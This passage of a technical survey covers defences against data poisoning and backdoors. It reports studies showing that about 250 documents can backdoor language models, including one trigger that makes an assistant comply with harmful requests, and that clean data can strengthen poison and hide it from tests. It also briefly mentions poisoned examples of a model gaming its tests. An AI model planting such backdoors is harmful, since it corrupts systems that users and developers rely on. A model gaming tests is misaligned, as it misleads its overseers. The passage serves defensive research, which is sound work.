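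RandEigen instead compresses each update into a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries, about 1,250 numbers for the image model. This roughly preserves the distances between updates, so the server can look for the top eigenvector in the compressed data. RandEigen stops when the largest variance barely changes from one round to the next, so it needs neither a fixed threshold nor the value of the clean variance.

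The table shows the accuracy of the trained models when 20% of clients are malicious, except in the rows without an attack, where none are. The image task is to recognise handwritten digits.

| Task and attack | Plain average | Earlier filter | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Digits, attack on trimmed means | 14.7% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Digits, HiDRA | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
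| Sentences, no attack | 94.5% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Sentences, HiDRA | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

RandEigen took about 2 seconds per training step, compared with more than 30 for the earlier filter and less than a hundredth of a second for a plain average on the digits. Without an attack, it lost up to two percentage points of accuracy because some honest updates are outliers too.

The HiDRA results are limited evidence of RandEigen's robustness because, as Lee and colleagues note, the attack is tailored to a fixed threshold, which RandEigen doesn't have. An attacker who knew RandEigen's stopping rule might do better, and these tests didn't include an attack designed against it. The evidence for RandEigen's good performance is mainly empirical because the proven bound is loose. The bound applies to corruption below 1/12, and at 5% corruption it allows an error of about 190 times the largest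 standard deviation of the clean updates.

### Genuine points that look like outliers

The guarantees allow a filter to remove some genuine points, because removing them hardly changes the overall mean. But they do not protect a small group whose share of the data is below the corruption level.

One of the 2017 experiments used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. An earlier study found that the two main directions of variation in these data reproduce a rough map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues added artificial points to a 20-dimensional version of the data, which ruined the map, and then mostly recovered it with their robust covariance estimate. Their filter removed most of the artificial points, but it also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset included only four people from Turkey, and losing some of them barely affects a map of the whole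 continent but would matter a great deal in a study of Turkish ancestry.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measured how much influence each participant keeps under medians, trimmed means and similar robust rules when four to six hospitals or regions train a model together. It did not test filters based on variance. In the experiment on heart-disease data from four hospitals, the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, had the most unusual updates. The robust rules that gave each hospital an equal vote reduced the Swiss hospital's influence to between 49% and 66% of an equal share.

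The largest group can also lose influence. In a skin-lesion dataset, the largest of six centres held 53% of the training images, but its updates were unusual, and the median cut its influence to 48% of an equal share. With no attacker present, balanced accuracy, which counts each type of lesion equally, fell from 49.6% with a plain average to 44.3% with the median. Reducing the influence of unusual participants doesn't always hurt accuracy, however. On the heart data, the median raised both the average accuracy and that of the worst-served hospital.

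If each centre is weighted by its number of images, a centre with more than half of the images decides the median by itself. One of the six skin-lesion centres was this large, so the other five had practically no influence on the model. When the largest centre was the attacker, accuracy fell to about 12% under most attacks.

Malkani also trained models without the attacking centre, to separate the attack's harm from the loss of that centre's honest data. With equal votes, losing the largest skin-lesion centre's data lowered the median's performance by 7.5 percentage points, and the attack itself lowered it by another 3.8.

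## Do these defences stop backdoors and targeted poisoning?

Projection bounds the error of an average, or of a model's average loss, on clean data. A backdoor causes harm on inputs that contain a trigger, which clean data almost never do, so a model can meet the bound and still contain a backdoor. Suppose one clean input in a million contains the trigger. A backdoored model that gets all of those inputs wrong, and is otherwise as accurate as a clean model, has an error rate at most one in a million higher. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, even a guarantee of zero excess loss would not rule out a backdoor.

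The cleaning step can also fail to stop backdoors. Its covariance filter leaves poisoned points in place when they add little variance, because they hardly move the mean. But a network trained on the remaining data can still learn a backdoor from them, so a defender has to remove nearly all of them.

### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, as most researchers assumed until recently. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that amount.

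Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which random text followed a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The table shows the resulting corruption level for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, along with the earlier bound on the error in a mean for data with variance at most σ².

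| Parameters | Training tokens | Corruption level | Bound on the error in a mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 0.017σ |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 0.009σ |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 0.005σ |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 0.004σ |

The bound shrinks as the dataset grows, but the backdoor works equally well in every row. The bound depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned, and 250 documents among billions are too small a fraction to noticeably change an average. But a network can learn a rare pattern from a few hundred examples, however much other text it trains on, because the other text doesn't contradict the pattern.

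A fixed number of poisoned points also becomes harder to detect as the dataset grows. Suppose a dataset of n points has clean data with variance 1 in each of d directions, and k poisoned points clustered at distance L from the clean mean. The cluster adds about kL²/n to the variance along one line. Random variation hides this increase unless it exceeds about √(d/n), so L must be at least about (dn)^(1/4)/√k for the cluster to be detectable. For 250 poisoned points in 1,000 dimensions, that distance is 11 when n is a million and 36 when n is a hundred million.

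Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

These experiments used simple behaviours and models much smaller than today's largest. They also don't show whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive realistic safety training. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

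### When clean data help the attacker

Clean data can even make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of numbers, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these examples alone, never answered in German.

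They then added lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. After fine-tuning on data that included 100,000 of these clean examples, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none otherwise. Longer training on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect.

The corruption level ε, the poisoned share of the data, had fallen from 100% to 4.8%. The projection's error bound can only improve as ε falls, so here it moves in the opposite direction to the poisoning's actual effect. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was zero when all the data were clean, 59% when 30% were poisoned, and zero again when all were poisoned.

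Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always appears with the number task, so the model can attribute the German habit to either. During training, it attributes the habit mostly to the task, the more prominent feature. The habit then doesn't show on ordinary questions because they don't involve number lists. Clean examples contain the task without the habit, so the model can attribute the habit only to the name.

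In their simplified model, the share of the habit that appears in ordinary conversation is

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists attributing the habit to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

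The formula also fits several other results. Removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the effect, and so did replacing the clean number lists with unrelated instructions. The effect still required at least about 500 poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean ones.

Adding clean data can also strengthen the effect of poison that doesn't use hidden signals in number lists. In one experiment, a small image classifier trained on 500 images of digits, each with a white patch and the false label 7. It then labelled 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests under a prompt that asked for this behaviour. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

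Clean data do not always help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of models trained on human preferences, in which attacks failed when less than about 5% of the data were poisoned. One of their own models learned German from poisoned examples alone once there were enough. Their language experiments used two small models, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown. Still, a defender who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with good data.

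### Looking inside the network

Robust statistics is most likely to work against backdoors when it is applied to a network's internal representations instead of its inputs. A network that has learned a backdoor must respond strongly to the trigger, so the poisoned examples may have unusual representations even if their inputs look normal.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this idea in a defence with four steps:

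1. Train the network on all the data, including the poison.
2. For each label, collect the list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for each example.
3. Find the direction in which these lists vary most, and score each example by its squared deviation along it.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the attacker might have added, and train a new network on the rest.

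"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" proves that projecting the data onto its direction of greatest variance separates clean from poisoned examples almost completely if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. Here σ² is an upper bound on the variance of each group, and ε is the poisoned share. The required distance is 7.7σ at 10% corruption and 24σ at 1%. It would be about 1,900σ at the lowest corruption level where the attack by Souly and colleagues succeeded.

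The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The attacker added 250 or 500 images with a small coloured mark and a false label. In the 16 main tests, marked images fooled the undefended network 74% to 99.9% of the time. The defence left ten or fewer poisoned images in 14 of these tests and 57 in the worst one. After retraining, marked images fooled the network at most 0.8 percentage points more often than they fooled a network trained on clean data. The same analysis failed when applied to the raw images, and earlier robust training methods, including gradient-based ones, also failed.

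The method uses only the direction of greatest variance, but clean images may vary more in some other direction than in the one that separates the poison. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by estimating the clean covariance robustly and rescaling the representations so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, which makes the poisoned ones stand out more. It then scores the rescaled points by quantum entropy, which covers several directions at once.

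In theory, robust covariance estimation needs on the order of d²/ε² points in d dimensions. The representations had 4,096 dimensions, so d² alone is about 17 million, but each class had only 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the data to at most about 100 dimensions. It tries different numbers of dimensions and keeps the one that makes the suspected outliers stand out most.

The table shows how often a single-pixel trigger fooled the final network on CIFAR-10.

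| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures made the backdoor stronger because they removed clean images instead of poisoned ones. SPECTRE found 124 of the 125 with its robust covariance estimate, 51 with the ordinary covariance, and none without the rescaling. It also removed nearly all the poison in the other attacks Hayase and colleagues tested, including ones where every poisoned image had a plausible label.

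No theorem covers this whole procedure for a real network. The covariance guarantee assumes that the clean representations are Gaussian, and nothing ensures that training will separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves that, in a simplified setting, a defence that uses SPECTRE as its filter prevents the model from learning backdoors.

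### How the defences fare in newer tests

Recent results are much less consistent. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested spectral signatures on CIFAR-10 with 1%, 5% and 10% of all training images poisoned. The probability that a random poisoned image scored higher than a random clean one was 0.93, 0.81 and 0.55 respectively, where guessing gives 0.5. At 10% poisoning, the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

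Part of this decline comes from the way Tamang ranked images within each class. Even perfect separation in the poisoned class would have given only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. The detector was therefore still working well at 5% but failed at 10%, where the poisoned class held 5,000 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones. The overall mean of two equal groups lies halfway between them, so squared deviations from it don't distinguish them. The poison reached the familiar limit of one half with only 10% of the dataset because the attacker put it all in one class.

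On models that summarise computer code, the standard version of spectral signatures mostly worked either very well or hardly at all. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. After the defence, the backdoor's success rate was 0% in four of the nine cases, 39% in one and at least 98% in the other four.

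Better settings helped, but none worked in every case. They lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 4% in one case, but it stayed at 99% in another. The best settings also depended on the attack. Le and colleagues found them by measuring how well the backdoor still worked, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do.

They also found that the share of poisoned examples a defence removes is a poor predictor of whether it stops the backdoor, and that the share of the remaining data that is clean is a much better one. If 10% of the data are poisoned and a defence removes nine tenths of the poison, about 1% of the remaining data are still poisoned, and in these experiments 1% was enough for an attack to succeed every time. Removing most of the poison may therefore do nothing to stop a backdoor, although it would be a good result when estimating a mean.

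SPECTRE has performed better, but not perfectly. In *SCR* (2026), it detected an average of 86% of poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 66% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes. Against one attack on Tiny ImageNet, it found only about half of 1,000 poisoned images. The method *SCR* introduces detected more than 99% on both datasets. In *RPP* (2026), which studies datasets with classes of unequal size, the detection rate of spectral signatures ranged from 93% to zero.

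A newer filter, *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), scores each training example by its own gradient, without comparing it with other examples. The score measures how widely the gradient is spread across different directions, because poisoned examples tend to have more spread-out gradients. On Llama-2-7B, the filter found every poisoned example in 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the backdoor never worked after training on the remaining data. However, the filter also removed clean examples, which made up over 40% of the removals on one dataset. All four attacks were older than the filter, so none had been designed to evade it.

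### Certified defences

Testing a defence against known attacks can't show how much damage a new one would do. In 2017, Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed a way to bound the damage from every attack that passes a given outlier test. The defender fixes a region of acceptable points, for example those within some distance of the centre of their class, and discards everything outside it. The defender then trains a model on the remaining points by minimising an average loss that is never negative.

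1. With enough clean data, the model's loss on new clean data is close to its loss on the clean training points.
2. Adding the loss on the poisoned points that passed the test can only increase the total.
3. The trained model minimises this total, so its loss is at most the highest minimum that any set of acceptable poisoned points could produce.

For a convex loss, such as that of a support vector machine, an algorithm can compute a bound on this worst case and a candidate attack that shows how tight the bound is. Two image datasets were provably hard to damage with a simple outlier test in place, but 3% poisoned data could raise the error rate on a set of film reviews from 12% to 23%.

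The certificate holds only if the attacker cannot influence the outlier test. If the defender calculates the class centres from poisoned data, the attacker can move the centres and therefore the acceptable region, and the bound must account for this. Computing the certificate also requires a clean dataset, and the test must keep enough clean points to represent the population. So the method is better suited to measuring how vulnerable a trusted dataset would be to poisoning than to certifying data of unknown origin.

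The certificate bounds the average loss on clean inputs, so it also has the gap described at the start of this section. Tran and colleagues point out that the 2017 evaluation covered only attacks that lower ordinary test accuracy. Later attacks have defeated several defences that remove outliers.

### Poisoning aimed at a single prediction

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get one particular input wrong. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) analyses how well any learner can resist this in two-label classification. The attacker sees the training set and the target with its true label, then changes up to a fraction ε of the training examples. The target is drawn at random from the clean distribution, so the theory covers ordinary inputs but not artificial triggers.

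The answer depends on the VC dimension d, which measures the flexibility of the set of rules the learner can choose from. If some rule labels all clean data correctly, the best achievable error is of order dε, as Steve Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2022. If no rule does, the best achievable excess error is of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors, as Chornomaz and colleagues proved. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1%, dε is 1% and √(dε) is 10%.

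In the second case, the learner must make some random choices. Suppose the learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next will land on whichever side came up more often. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss and can change 1% of the record can nearly always reverse the majority. The learner is then wrong about 98% of the time, although blind guessing would be wrong only half the time. Hanneke and colleagues showed that every learner without randomness can fail in this way.

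A better rule predicts heads with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the share of heads rises from 40% to 60%. Changing 1% of the tosses moves that probability by only 5 percentage points, so the error on the fair coin is 55%. When nobody attacks, the rule still sometimes predicts the less likely side of a biased coin, which adds at most 2.5 percentage points to the error.

In general, the best range extends about √ε on either side of one half. A wider range would add too much error on clean data, and a narrower one would make the probability change faster, giving an attacker more influence over it. Any good rule must go from nearly always predicting tails to nearly always predicting heads within a range of about this width, so somewhere in that range a change of ε in the data must move the probability by about √ε. By contrast, an attacker who doesn't know the next toss can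 make the majority rule choose the wrong side only if the coin is nearly fair, which adds at most about 2 points of error here.

Dimension matters when there are d coins and the target is a toss of one of them. The attacker can use the whole budget on that coin's tosses, which are only about 1/d of the data, so the corruption level for that coin is about dε. For general problems, Chornomaz and colleagues' learner picks a rule at random, strongly favouring rules with few errors on the training data. Methods for protecting privacy use the same technique because their output must also depend very little on any small group of records.

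The learner doesn't have to keep the random choice secret. In the coin example, the learner can draw a number between 0 and 1 in advance and predict heads if the number is below the calculated probability. An attacker who sees the number can change the prediction only if the number falls in the range over which the attack moves the probability. For a 1% attack, that happens 5% of the time, whether or not the attacker knows the number.

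More data can't remove the √(dε) error. For every learner, there is a fixed distribution on which an attacker can force an error of this order at arbitrarily large sample sizes. But the theory gives little guidance for modern networks. A network with a million parameters typically has a VC dimension of at least about a million, so changing even one image among 50,000 makes dε at least about 20, and the bound allows any error at all. The corresponding bound for clean data also allows any error for such a network, yet networks of this size often predict well, so the theory doesn't settle how vulnerable they are to targeted attacks.
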